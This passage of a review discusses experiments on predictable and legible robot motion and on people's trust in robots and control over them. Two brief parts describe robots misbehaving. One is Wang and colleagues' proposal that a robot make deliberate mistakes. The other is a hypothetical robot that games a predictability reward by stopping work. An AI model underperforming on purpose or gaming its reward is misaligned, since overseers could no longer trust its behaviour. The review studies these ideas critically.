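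The five answers suggest that the problem lies less in the formula for predictability than in the cost function it uses. People unfamiliar with a robot's body don't know which motions are efficient for it, and their guesses differ. Marta's grandson may expect her robot to reach as he would. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a robot could learn a person's expectations from demonstrations, or that people could get used to the robot. Their preliminary results on the second idea were mixed, because familiarity helped much less when the robot moved less naturally.

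### Too much exaggeration

With two possible goals, the model implies that more exaggeration always makes the goal clearer, so a computer that follows it can bend the path without limit. Dragan and Srinivasa suspected that real people would at some point stop comparing the two goals and decide that the robot was broken or doing something else, so they capped the path's cost.

Dragan and Srinivasa showed a moving dot to people online to find where the cap should be, and collected 297 usable answers. One group saw the direct path, and six others saw paths with caps of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. The legibility score rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off. It did not fall significantly at the highest caps, although they had expected it to.

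With a very high cap, however, people tended either to answer almost at once or to wait until the end, a split that was not visible in the average. The researchers therefore ran a follow-up in which 90 people saw the first half of a path and then had to name the goal. Participants were more confident and accurate with a cap of 40 than with a cap of 320. With the higher cap, they were also more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object.

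The finding that too much exaggeration confuses people comes from this smaller follow-up. The cap of 40 applies to one simple scene, and Dragan and Srinivasa list finding the right cap for other situations as an unsolved problem.

### Working beside a moving arm

Participants who watch a video cannot act on their predictions. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had people work next to a real robot. They compared predictable and legible motion with what they call functional motion, which is planned to reach the goal and avoid collisions without regard to how it looks to people.

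In each round, the robot reached for a cup, and the participant had to work out which one and put the matching ingredients on a tray. Eighteen people did this with each kind of motion. The main measure was coordination time, which ran from the robot's first movement until the participant named the right cup or began to reach for the right ingredients.

When the cup was hard to guess, coordination took longest with functional motion. It took a third less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants coordinated faster with legible motion. When the cup was easy to guess, legible motion had no advantage.

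Dragan reports that people finished the whole task sooner with predictable than with functional motion, but the further gain from legible motion was not statistically significant. In the recordings, some people identified the cup early and then looked back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred legible motion overall.

One participant noticed that the cups came up in a repeating order and from then on coordinated with the functional robot almost immediately. Erratic movement does little harm to someone who already knows what the robot will do, so a regular routine can partly replace legible motion. Marta's robot probably does many of the same errands every day, so legible motion may matter less in her home than it did in the laboratory.

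The participants also rated legible motion as at least as predictable as direct motion, although it was less efficient and they could not have anticipated its shape. Some described the direct path as going towards the wrong cup at first. Dragan suggests that people who find a movement helpful come to see it as natural. If so, people's ratings of a robot's predictability partly measure how helpful they found its movement.

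### Plans whose first steps reveal the rest

Someone who knows a robot's goal may still need to know the order of its actions. Marta may know that her robot is collecting the dirty cups from every room but not when it will be in the hall. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues choose the order of a robot's actions so that the first few make the rest easy to predict. They were motivated partly by accidents in which operators misunderstood what an automated system was about to do.

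They call a plan *t*-predictable if an observer who knows the overall goal and has seen the first *t* steps can work out the remaining ones. Like Dragan and Srinivasa, they assume that people expect efficiency:

*P*(the actual ending) = *e*^(−cost of that ending) / sum of *e*^(−cost) over all possible endings

The planner searches for the plan that maximizes this probability. It can choose both the beginning and the end of the plan, whereas a legible movement has to convey a goal that is already fixed.

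Suppose Marta's robot can start in the kitchen or the bedroom at the same cost. If it starts in the kitchen, it has two sensible ways to finish the round, with costs of 10 and 10.2 units. The lower-cost ending has a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^(−0.2)), or 55 per cent, so Marta can do little better than guess. If it starts in the bedroom, the two endings have costs of 11 and 14 units, and the lower-cost one has a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^(−3)), or 95 per cent. Starting in the bedroom adds one unit of cost but gives Marta a good idea of when she can cross the hall without meeting the robot.

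Considering only two endings, as in the example, is often enough. Fisac and colleagues compared a planner that evaluates every ending with one that evaluates only the two most efficient. For plans meant to be clear after one step, both planners chose the same order of actions in 242 of 270 random layouts.

The formula ignores how efficient the first *t* steps are. A planner that follows it strictly may therefore start with one or two very inefficient steps if they make the rest obvious. This affected how people felt about the robots in the experiments.

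In an online test, 200 people saw three robots in turn, each of which had to visit five or six targets. Depending on their group, people watched each robot visit none, one or two targets, then clicked on the rest in the order they expected. One robot always took the shortest route. Another planned its route so that the remaining order would be clear after one step, and the third did the same for two steps. Predictions were generally most accurate when the number of steps the robot planned for matched the number people had seen. But when people had seen two steps, the robot that planned for two was not significantly easier to predict than the one that planned for one.

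The model's estimates of people's accuracy correlated closely with their actual accuracy (*r* = 0.87). But Fisac and colleagues had chosen layouts where the model predicted the largest gains and where the three robots took different routes. In many real tasks, the shortest route would be just as easy to predict.

People did not always prefer the robot they predicted best. One participant complained that a robot "starts out in the worst way and then goes in weird directions". Among people who saw two steps, the robot that planned for two steps was no more popular than the robot that planned for one, but both were more popular than the efficient robot. Fisac and colleagues expect that a robot should balance clarity at several points in the plan.

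They then had 14 people use their predictions in a game. A wheeled robot drove to five targets on the floor while each participant steered a small toy robot with a phone. The participant had to reach the third, fourth and fifth targets before the wheeled robot and switch off sensors there, or they lost the round. People won significantly more rounds with the robot that planned to be clear after one step than with the efficient one, and 12 of the 14 preferred it. The game included layouts where the efficient robot had been easier to predict online, which makes this a fairer comparison than the online test.

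The wheeled robot did not respond to the participants, so they could not control its route. They could still achieve a result that they achieved less often with the efficient robot. Being able to predict a robot's behaviour can therefore increase what a person can do, even when the robot does not respond to them. The game did not test the larger gain that Salge and Polani expect from a robot that does respond.

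### Rewarding the robot for correct guesses

Fisac and colleagues plan whole sequences in a world without accidents. If a robot may slip or meet a closed door, a fixed sequence is less useful. Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, instead reward the robot at every step for matching what an observer believes it will do next. They assume that the observer knows the robot's task, works out which moves would be efficient and guesses evenly among the best ones:

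Reward for a move = (probability that the observer guesses that move) − 1

In a corridor with only one sensible move, an efficient robot gets a reward of 0. In an open room with two equally good moves, the observer guesses right half the time, so the robot gets −0.5 on average. The total reward over a journey is minus the expected number of wrong guesses.

Lepers and colleagues tested the method on grid worlds, which are simulated floor plans divided into squares. The robot chose corridors over open rooms, even when the corridor took a little longer, and it crossed rooms by heading to a wall and following it.

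Lepers and colleagues also considered rewarding the robot for being where the observer expects it to be, and found a flaw. Suppose Marta's robot is pushing a stiff door that gives way one time in ten. She expects it to keep pushing, so she also expects it to still be outside the door a moment later. A robot rewarded only for matching her guess about its position could stop pushing and stay there forever, and her guess would always be right. Their example shows why predictability cannot be a robot's only aim. They prove that a robot rewarded for predictable moves rather than predictable positions does reach its goal under standard assumptions.

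In a further test, 20 people guessed each move of three robots in seven mazes, and the researchers analysed the answers of 19. One robot chose at random among the shortest routes. The second also took a shortest route but always broke ties in the same order within a maze. The third used the new method. The average errors, summed over the seven mazes, were about 32 for the random robot, 17 for the fixed-order robot and 10 for the robot using the new method.

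Most of the difference between the last two came from the largest maze, which the researchers had designed so that knowing the second robot's habits would not help much. There, people made 10.1 errors with the robot that had fixed habits and 2.3 with the new method. In the five smallest mazes, they made slightly fewer errors with the fixed habits, 4.6 in total against 6.2. The model had predicted more errors with that robot because it did not account for people learning its habits, which they did very quickly.

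That gives some support to Salge and Polani's claim that people can learn a consistent pattern without instructions. The support is indirect because the participants were learning how the robot moved on its own. They pressed a key to record each guess, but this did not affect the robot.

### When people step in to correct a robot

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, measured human intervention directly. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour. If they thought the arm was going wrong, they could take hold of it and push it towards the right place. The arm gave way to any push and, once released, carried on to the nearest hole.

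Each group of ten people had a robot that, left alone, would have succeeded in either 75 or 25 per cent of attempts. Its motion was predictable (short and direct), legible (exaggerated towards its target hole) or illegible (heading for other holes first). The robot followed set paths and everyone received the full payment, but participants believed that it was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often.

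Wang and colleagues expected people to correct legible motion earlier, because they would see sooner where the arm was going. They also expected people to trust the competent robot more and so to correct it later. The averages were as follows:

| Motion and measure | Robot that succeeds 75% of the time | Robot that succeeds 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable: seconds before the correction | 13.5 | 14.3 |
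| Legible: seconds before the correction | 13.6 | 14.8 |
| Predictable: share of the path still to go | 14.2% | 4.6% |
| Legible: share of the path still to go | 16.1% | 4.4% |

People corrected the competent robot earlier than the less competent one, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They typically let the less competent robot's arm cover more than 95 per cent of its path before correcting it. The study found no evidence that legible motion led to earlier corrections than predictable motion.

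Wang and colleagues suggest that people correct a less competent robot later because they give it the benefit of the doubt, while holding a competent robot to a higher standard. People may also be saving effort. They corrected the less competent robot about 47 times each and the competent one about 18 times, and someone who has to correct three attempts out of four may let the arm do most of the work before giving it a short push. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a robot that often needs correcting may get its corrections late.

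The experiment may also have failed to detect any benefit of legible motion because half of the robot's mistakes were near misses, in which the arm headed towards the right hole but missed it slightly. An exaggerated approach would help people notice early that the arm was heading for the wrong colour, but it would not reveal a near miss.

### Missed and unnecessary corrections

Wang and colleagues also examined how often people misjudged whether to step in, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They report that people failed to correct 11.3 per cent of the less competent robot's mistakes and only 2.8 per cent of the competent robot's, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

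The less competent robot was heading for a mistake in 48 of its 64 attempts. If people had missed 11.3 per cent of those, each person would have left about five mistakes and at most 16 successful attempts uncorrected. Mistakes would then have made up at least a quarter of the uncorrected attempts, but the paper reports 4.1 per cent.

The numbers fit if the labels on the two rates were swapped. Each person would then have missed 4.1 per cent of 48 mistakes, or about two. Two mistakes among the roughly 17 attempts they left alone is close to 11.3 per cent. The same check works for the competent robot. If the labels were swapped, people missed 7.1 per cent of the competent robot's mistakes, a higher share than with the less competent robot, as the researchers had first expected. The difference disappears without the first eight attempts.

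The figures for unnecessary corrections have a similar problem. The paper reports that people corrected 9.8 per cent of the competent robot's successful attempts and 2.0 per cent of the other robot's, but its counts of corrections suggest roughly 6 per cent for both. Only the original data could resolve this discrepancy. Until it is resolved, the timing results are safer to use than the accuracy results.

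The labels matter for robots that learn from their users, because such robots often treat the absence of a correction as approval. Wang and colleagues advise designers to rely less on silence when the robot is competent. If the labels are swapped, the advice should be reversed, because about one in nine uncorrected attempts by the less competent robot would then have been mistakes, compared with one in 36 by the competent one.

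They also suggest that a competent robot might make occasional harmless mistakes on purpose, so that people get out of the habit of correcting it unnecessarily. There is doubt about the figures, and deliberate mistakes would also make the robot harder to predict. If Marta's robot sometimes put a spoon in the wrong drawer on purpose, she would find it harder to tell when something was really wrong with it.

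Legible motion did not significantly improve people's judgement about whether a correction was necessary. When people pushed the arm harder or for longer, it generally ended up slightly closer to the right position. With the less competent robot, this link was weaker for legible than for predictable motion, which the paper reports as a disadvantage of legible motion. However, the link was weak in all conditions, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.18.

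With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of legible motion. The timing analysis also treats about 1,950 corrections as independent, although they came from only 60 people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the differences look more certain than they are.

The arm accepted every correction, so people in all the groups could change what it did, but the groups differed in when people used that ability. Marta's robot might always stop when she raises her palm, but if she usually raises it only when the cup is already tipping, the tea will still spill.

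### Measuring how many outcomes a person can bring about

In nearly all of these experiments, each trial had one right answer. Participants had to identify the correct object, guess the next move or get a shape into the hole of the same colour. Such experiments can show whether people foresee a robot's behaviour and act on it in time. They provide little evidence about control, because nobody asked the participants to produce different outcomes with the same robot.

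A closer test could use much the same equipment. An experimenter would name one of four holes at random, ask the participant to get the shape into it, and repeat this until every hole had come up many times. If people succeeded 90 per cent of the time with a consistent robot, whichever hole was named, their goal-based power would be log₂(4 × 0.9²), or 1.70 bits. If they succeeded 60 per cent of the time with an erratic robot, it would be 0.53 bits. Comparing people's first attempts with later ones would also show how long they took to learn what the robot does.

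The participants also knew much more about the robot's purpose than people usually would outside the laboratory. They could see the two objects that might be its goal, or knew that it had to visit every target. Marta's robot could be heading into the hall to fetch her glasses, recharge, follow the cat or do something she has never seen it do. Dragan and Srinivasa's model can assign probabilities only to goals on its list. In their follow-up, people who saw a very exaggerated path began to suspect a goal that was not on the list.

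The sessions were short, about half an hour in the Fisac and Lepers studies, and each study used only one or two physical robots or simulated figures on a screen. People who live with a robot for months may learn its habits so well that legible motion no longer matters, as happened within minutes to the participant who noticed the order of the cups. They may also stop watching the robot closely, and then even a clear movement would not prompt them to step in.

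## Experiments on trust, patience and the sense of control

Most experiments on predictable robots measure whether people trust the robot, put up with its mistakes, enjoy its company or feel in charge of it. These reactions matter to people who live with robots, but they are only indirect evidence of control, because someone may like a robot they can't steer or dislike one that reliably does what they signal.

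### Patience with a robot that takes orders

Mubin and Bartneck (2015), in *Do as I say*, came closer than most to measuring control itself. They had 24 university students and staff guide a small Lego robot to coloured rectangles with spoken commands such as "turn left", so that it could shoot balls at a target. A hidden experimenter operated the robot. Each person played two rounds, one with a robot that had arms and a face and one with a plain robot, and belonged to one of four groups:

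- The robot carried out every command correctly.
- The robot always got one command wrong. For example, it turned left whether the player said "left" or "right".
- The robot got 30 per cent of commands wrong at random, but corrected itself immediately and apologised.
- The robot got 30 per cent of commands wrong at random and did not correct itself.

Mubin and Bartneck classed the first two robots as predictable. Among the 23 people with usable data, those with a predictable robot finished sooner, gave fewer commands and paused longer between commands.

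After each round, participants also compared pairs of tones, supposedly to calibrate the robot's speech system. The tones always differed, and the task ended only when the participant called a pair identical, so it measured how long people would put up with a tedious job to help the robot. Those who had used a predictable robot kept going longer. The robot's body made no significant difference, but some participants barely noticed that the two Lego machines were different robots.

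The playing time and the number of commands reflect actual control, because players had to get the robot to particular places. However, one of the two predictable robots made no mistakes. A robot that makes more mistakes needs more commands, whether or not its mistakes follow a pattern.

Only one measure directly compared consistent mistakes with erratic ones, and it involved about a dozen people. After a wrong move, they waited longer before giving the next command if the robot's mistakes were consistent. Mubin and Bartneck interpret this as patience, but it could also be thinking time, since the player has to work out that a robot that only turns left can face right after three left turns. Some players stopped using the faulty command, which supports Salge and Polani's expectation that people learn a consistent mapping by trying it out.

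The tone task is the purest measure of patience, since the robot's mistakes could not directly affect how long the task took. It also gave the weakest result. Mubin and Bartneck report a p-value of 0.05, but their test statistic corresponds to nearly 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They give no effect sizes and say they want to confirm the results with more participants.

Small irregularities in a robot's response may matter less as people gain experience. In the remote-control study by Sobol-Shikler and colleagues, users preferred a "forward" command that adapted to the surroundings. The way the robot moved affected performance mainly while people were learning, and experience then made up for minor variations in its response. The study measured preference and performance with a single command, not users' sense of control.

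### How much control people want over a household robot

In *How does peoples' perception of control depend on the criticality* (2019), Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues asked how much people want to decide for themselves. At the University of Hertfordshire, fifty people aged 19 to 80 did four tasks with a wheeled robot that had a tray and a tablet, in an ordinary house that the university had converted for research. They did each task twice, once with the robot making the decisions and once making the decisions themselves.

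In all four tasks, participants felt more in control when they made the decisions. Their preferences were less uniform:

| Task | What the participant could decide | Preferred to decide | Preferred the robot to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a Lego figure | When to see the next instruction | 78% | 20% |
| Booking a blood test | Which appointment to take | 84% | 12% |
| Dancing | Which step the robot copied | 48% | 26% |
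| Carrying biscuits | Which way the robot drove | 16–18% | 78% |

(The article gives two figures for the people who preferred to steer the biscuits, and one passage swaps the two conditions. The abstract confirms that most people preferred the robot to drive itself.)

Chanseau and colleagues found no significant correlation between how critical people considered a task and how they preferred to do it. They defined critical tasks as those that have to be done safely, correctly and with attention to detail, and had expected people to want more control over them. Participants rated the blood test and the biscuits as equally critical, with a median of 4 out of 5, but had opposite preferences for how to do them.

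The subject of the decision seems to explain the preferences better. An appointment at nine differs from one at four in ways that matter to the patient, and people felt infantilised when the robot chose for them. With the biscuits, most people wanted the same result whether or not they steered, and they said the robot was faster and less effort when it drove itself. One participant, however, wanted to steer so that he could send the biscuits to a different table. In terms of goal-based power, steering let people reach more outcomes, but few of them had a goal that required it.

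The dancing task is the closest to Salge and Polani's argument. The participant stepped left, right, forwards or backwards. One robot copied the step, and the other made a different one at random. The participant had 2 bits of influence over the copying robot's next step. If the other robot chose evenly among the three remaining steps, the participant had only about 0.42 bits of influence over it, because each step ruled out one response. People felt more in control of the copying robot, but fewer than half preferred it and a quarter were undecided. Many were also unsure what a robot's dance was supposed to look like, so this is weak evidence about how people value responsiveness in general.

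An earlier experiment by the same group found a link between anxiety towards robots and perceived control, but this does not show whether a lack of control makes people anxious or anxious people feel less in control. The experiment used only one task, in which a robot companion arranged for a second robot to do the cleaning. People with a stronger general desire for control were more likely to want an autonomous robot. With four tasks and fifty people, Chanseau and colleagues found no such correlation in any task.

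### The feeling of causing an outcome

The *sense of agency* is the feeling of causing an outcome through one's own action. It is a form of perceived control that usually concerns something the person has just done. Researchers can measure it with a questionnaire or indirectly. When people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, they tend to judge the gap as shorter than it was. Many psychologists treat this shortening, called intentional or temporal binding, as a sign that people feel they caused the tone.

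Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied this measure to flying. Participants in a simulator changed an aircraft's course when an alarm warned of a conflict. They chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to carry it out, and the computer took over different amounts of this work, as the review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes. Participants then estimated the time between their last key press and a message telling them whether they had succeeded. Their estimates grew longer as the computer did more, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. Their explicit judgements of their agency were related to these estimates.

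Predictability alone can strengthen the sense of control. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of how people experience acting with machines, describes an experiment in which participants rated their control higher when their action had the expected effect. A cue also appeared before each action, too briefly for them to notice. When the effect was unexpected, they felt more in control if the cue had matched their response. The cue made choosing easier but gave them no extra influence over the result, so the sense of control depends partly on factors other than actual control.

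Good performance can strengthen the sense of control. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) cites a pointing task by Wen and colleagues in which a computer ignored participants' wrong commands. Participants felt more in control with this help than when the computer carried out every command. If Marta's robot ignored "left" whenever it calculated that she needed it on the right, she might feel more in control, but she couldn't send it left in those moments.

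This effect seems to have a limit. In work by Ueda and colleagues, which Vantrepotte and colleagues also cite, low to medium levels of assistance strengthened the sense of agency. Above 90 per cent automation, it weakened even though performance kept improving, apparently because people could no longer credit themselves with the result.

### Showing what the system will do next

If automation weakens the sense of agency partly because people can't tell what the system is about to do, advance notice might restore it. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (2018), tested this in two experiments with an aircraft supervision task, using messages that told participants what the system would do next. The messages improved performance and made participants more willing to accept the system's actions. Vantrepotte and colleagues, one of whom worked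 on the 2018 study, report that the messages also increased the sense of agency.

The improved performance suggests that the messages were useful as well as reassuring. But the improvement doesn't show that people gained control. As in the scripted hose task, advance notice alone doesn't let an operator change what happens next.

In other experiments, the system reported how confident it was in its choice. Participants in *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022) avoided obstacles and were only sometimes free to choose a direction. The confidence reports partly restored their sense of agency and made the system more acceptable.

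The follow-up by Vantrepotte and colleagues gave a more complicated result. They analysed data from 34 people who pressed an arrow key to avoid a cloud of dots drifting left or right. In half the trials, participants chose the direction. In the other half, the computer chose and they had to press the key it had marked. The computer's accuracy was lower than, similar to or higher than the participants'. On half the trials, it displayed its confidence. A sound followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay between the two.

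People liked the system more when it was more reliable, and its average usefulness score rose from 45 at low reliability to 67 at high reliability. On the binding measure, however, participants underestimated the delay by 159 milliseconds with the least reliable system and by 127 with the most reliable one, which would mean they felt more agency with the system that made more mistakes. Reliability had a moderate effect on the time estimates (partial eta squared 0.22) and a much larger one on usefulness (0.64).

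Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted this. They argue that people make more effort when they can't rely on a system, and that the time estimates reflect this effort. The difference appeared only when the system displayed its confidence, which suggests to them that the display helps people judge how much effort a decision needs. Their abstract also reports a stronger sense of agency with the more explicable system, but the analysis found no significant overall effect of the display on the time estimates.

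A comparison within the same data casts doubt on the measure as evidence of control. When the system displayed no confidence, participants underestimated the delay by 156 milliseconds if the computer had chosen for them and by 121 if they had chosen freely. Underestimation, the supposed sign of agency, was therefore greater when they had no choice. This may be because whichever key they pressed caused the sound, so choosing between the keys made no difference to it. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, used a questionnaire instead and notes that recent work has questioned whether indirect measures predict outcomes for users.

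Advance notice does not always help, even by people's own ratings. *Mitigating Unpredictable Robot Actions for Fluent Human-Robot Interaction*, a master's thesis by Prümm (2024), tested two ways to soften the effect of a robot's unexpected actions. Either the robot hinted at the action with a movement beforehand, or participants heard about the change before they met the robot. The experiment found no evidence that either method made participants rate the robot as more predictable or trustworthy, though a single null result cannot rule out an effect. Prümm suggests changing the design before giving up on the idea. The aircraft messages were a regular part of the task, whereas this robot first behaved consistently and then broke its pattern.

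### Shared steering and delegated tasks

Two studies from 2026 show how much people's sense of control can differ from other benefits. In *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction* (Kille, Panchea and colleagues, 2026), participants pushed a powered wheelchair from one doorway to another. Sensors in the handles measured each push, and motors turned the wheelchair accordingly. In two of the three conditions, a computer also steered to keep the wheelchair near the participant's average path from earlier runs. In one of these, it steered along the whole route. In the other, it steered strongly at the two ends and hardly at all in the middle, where people's paths naturally vary most.

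Each participant made 15 runs per condition without knowing how the conditions differed. The averages for the 18 people whose data were usable were as follows:

| Steering help | Sense of agency (1 to 7) | User experience (−3 to 3) | Perceived usefulness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.69 | 0.41 | 4.67 |
| Along the whole route | 4.81 | 1.17 | 5.08 |
| Mainly at the two ends | 5.48 | 1.10 | 5.33 |

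People felt less agency when the computer steered along the whole route than when it helped mainly at the ends, a fairly large difference (Cohen's *d* = 0.77). But they rated the two kinds of help about equally on user experience, and both well above no help. Help at the ends received the highest usefulness ratings, a result emphasised in the abstract, but its advantage over constant help was not statistically significant. The wheelchair reached the goal about equally accurately in all three conditions.

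Constant steering made the wheelchair's path more repeatable, but people felt less in control. This does not necessarily contradict the claim that predictability supports control. A computer was adding to the participants' pushes without their knowledge, so the same push could turn the wheelchair by different amounts depending on where it was. Some participants said that it seemed to run on rails. Users may have found the wheelchair's response to a push harder to predict, even though its path had become easier for an engineer to predict. Participants did not have to predict anything or steer to several different places, so the study can't settle the point.

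It also provides little evidence about people who use wheelchairs, because the participants walked behind an empty one and most were in their twenties. Everyone started without help, so practice and novelty may explain part of the difference between help and no help. Kille and colleagues suggest that novelty may have raised the user-experience ratings.

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) studied delegation, where a person starts a task and leaves the rest to a machine. Participants pressed a key, which produced a beep, and the computer then carried out the task, ending with a final movement. Participants underestimated the time to the beep, which suggests that they felt they had caused it. They overestimated the interval that ended with the final movement and, according to the study, felt no agency over that outcome. The general and specific conditions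 did not differ significantly.

If this also holds for robots, people may underestimate how much control they have. Suppose Marta says "tea", the robot beeps, and five minutes later it brings her a cup. Her instruction caused both the beep and the tea, but she may feel that she caused only the beep. However, the conclusion is again based on time estimates, and according to the study, an event between the instruction and the outcome would be unusual in everyday use.

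### Trust as extended control

Researchers often use trust as the main measure of whether a robot behaves predictably enough. In *Trust as Extended Control*, Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021) propose an explanation for the link between trust and predictability based on active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to keep surprises small. When someone moves an arm and feels what they expected, they conclude that they moved it. Schoeller and colleagues argue that this process can extend to a robot. A person who can predict how the robot will respond to each of their actions can plan with it almost as they plan with their own body. In their account, trust is the person's confidence in those predictions.

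The theory also explains why distrust limits what a person attempts. If Marta knows how the robot will respond, she can plan several steps ahead, for example by having it lay the table while she dresses and fetch the soup when the bell rings. If she is unsure, her predictions become less reliable with every step, so she either plans one errand at a time or does the work herself.

Schoeller and colleagues draw on Salge and Polani's work and connect trust with empowerment, whereas empowerment depends on how the robot actually responds and trust on what the person believes about it. Suppose Marta's robot goes the wrong way one time in four when she signals left or right, but she believes it errs only one time in a hundred. By the earlier calculation, she has 0.19 bits of influence but thinks she has 0.92. Schoeller and colleagues recognise this gap and reproduce a diagram by the engineer Thomas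 Sheridan that plots trust against trustworthiness, with blind trust in one corner and missed opportunities in the opposite one.

Trust doesn't require influence, either. If a robot vacuums at nine every morning whatever Marta says, she can still trust it in the ordinary sense that she counts on it. That robot would fit Schoeller and colleagues' plain definition of trust, confidence that something will behave in beneficial and predictable ways, but not their definition in terms of responses to a person's actions.

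Their article reports no experiment. It proposes fitting the model to people's choices and checking which of the model's quantities match existing measures of trust. It also suggests that surprise could indicate that people rely on a robot too little, and boredom that they rely on it too much, since people may get bored with a robot that never surprises them and then stop checking it.

The theory would be difficult to test with current questionnaires, because many trust scales already include predictability. The scale in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) has items on how often the robot will behave predictably and act consistently, and on whether it is friendly and pleasant. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) includes the robot's responsiveness to the participant's needs among its trust items. If a more predictable robot scores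 higher on a scale that includes predictability, part of the increase comes from the predictability items themselves.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a six-item questionnaire that measures how predictable a system seems to its users. They tested it with 200 people who used a program that classifies shapes. In a second study, 200 people used a program that classifies the sentiment of a text, and Schuff and colleagues compared the ratings with trust and with how often users correctly predicted the program's output. Researchers have not yet established whether the questionnaire works as well for a robot that moves around a room and reacts to the person in it.

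Many studies still rely on a single rating. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), participants used a steering wheel and pedals to drive alongside a simulated autonomous car that was merging into traffic. They then rated their trust, their comfort and whether they could anticipate the car's actions. These ratings measure only how the encounter felt, although the participants' steering could in principle show how much they influenced the car.

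### Why unpredictable robots can seem more human

Some findings appear to favour unpredictable robots. Adam Waytz and colleagues reported in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010) that people attributed more humanlike minds to gadgets described as unpredictable. *Effects of anticipated human-robot interaction and predictability of robot behavior* (Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and Bobinger, 2011) varied whether people expected to meet a robot and how predictable its behaviour was supposed to be. Mubin and Bartneck, who appear to be summarising this study, write that unpredictability can make a robot seem more humanlike. They note that participants were given only a picture and a text. In their own experiment with real robots, the unpredictable ones also seemed somewhat more humanlike, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.07).

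These results don't conflict with the argument about control, because seeming human and being controllable are different outcomes. Waytz and colleagues even assume that people want control. They argue that people want to understand and predict the things around them, and can make sense of a puzzling machine by imagining that it has a mind. If Marta says that the robot is "in a mood today", she may be describing a machine whose behaviour she can't explain.

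Predictable robots may be less engaging, because people sometimes enjoy surprises. Mubin and Bartneck cite a study in which an unpredictable robot was more engaging, but note that it was the participant's opponent in a game. A fully predictable opponent offers little challenge. They also cite reports that owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo liked its unpredictability. In their own experiment, the robot's role was to carry out orders, and the players wanted it to obey them. They conclude that the robot's role matters, but they did not vary the role in their experiment.

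There is less evidence that predictable robots are boring. Mubin and Bartneck list boredom among the possible drawbacks of predictability but did not measure it, and Schoeller and colleagues derive the claim from a theory. The experiments in which people played or danced with a robot were also too short to show whether the participants would tire of it after a month.

A robot could also be surprising in some respects and reliable in others. Marta's robot might greet her with a different tune each morning and still stop every time she raises her palm. The surprises would reduce her control only if they affected something she was trying to achieve, or if she could no longer tell them from faults.

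### Following a robot that has made mistakes

Studies of overtrust show most clearly that a person's trust in a robot is not evidence of control over it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide participants to a room, and it guided half of them badly. Then artificial smoke filled the building and an alarm went off. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it make mistakes. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people did not leave by the way they had come in.

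In this experiment, people complied with the robot. Its signals determined where they went, and they had no way to send it to a different exit. In information-theoretic terms, the experiment showed a strong channel from the robot to the person, which is the direction Salge and Polani advised against rewarding.

People may follow a robot for reasons other than trust. Participants knew they were in a university experiment, and may have assumed that the researchers would not put them in real danger or that the robot was part of a test they were supposed to complete. They also had to decide quickly in smoke and noise. The result shows that people followed the robot in that situation despite its recent mistake, but it does not show how competent they thought it was.

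Overtrust can also reduce the control people have. If Marta trusts her robot so completely that she no longer looks up when it carries hot soup past her grandson, she will rate it highly on a trust questionnaire, but she won't notice when she needs to stop it.

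## Surveys, accident reports and robots in public use

### What surveys of robot users have measured

Surveys can reach many more people than a laboratory experiment, but few have asked about predictability or control directly. *The Impact of Social Expectations towards Robots on Human-Robot Interactions* (Syrdal, 2018) describes one that came close to doing so. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire left a computer running in an exhibition at the Science Gallery in Dublin, where visitors rated on a five-point scale how much they would like a robot of their own to be a servant, a friend, a tool, a colleague or a pet. Syrdal's abstract gives the sample as 400, although the 211 men and 214 women in the results add up to 425. Most were around 20 years old.

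Visitors who liked the idea of a servant also tended to like the idea of a tool (a correlation of 0.37), and those who wanted a friend tended to want a colleague (0.62). Syrdal named the first pair "control" and the second "equality", and treated the pet as a separate, smaller dimension. When visitors were grouped by their main use of computers, average scores ranged from 3.4 to 3.8 for control and from 2.2 to 2.9 for equality. Those who used computers mostly for work or study scored highest on control, and those who mostly played games scored highest on equality.

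However, Syrdal inferred "control" from two words. The questionnaire did not ask how much people wanted to steer the robot or how well they needed to predict its behaviour. Marta might want a servant so that she does not have to direct it, much as most people in Chanseau and colleagues' experiment were happy to let the robot find its own way with the biscuits.

Researchers have studied trust far more often. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled studies published between 1996 and 2010. The average correlation between trust and another factor was 0.26 across ten studies, and the average experimental effect was 0.71 standard deviations across eleven. Of all the factors, the robot's performance had the strongest link with trust (a correlation of 0.34 and an experimental effect of 0.71), but the experimental figure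 comes from only two studies.

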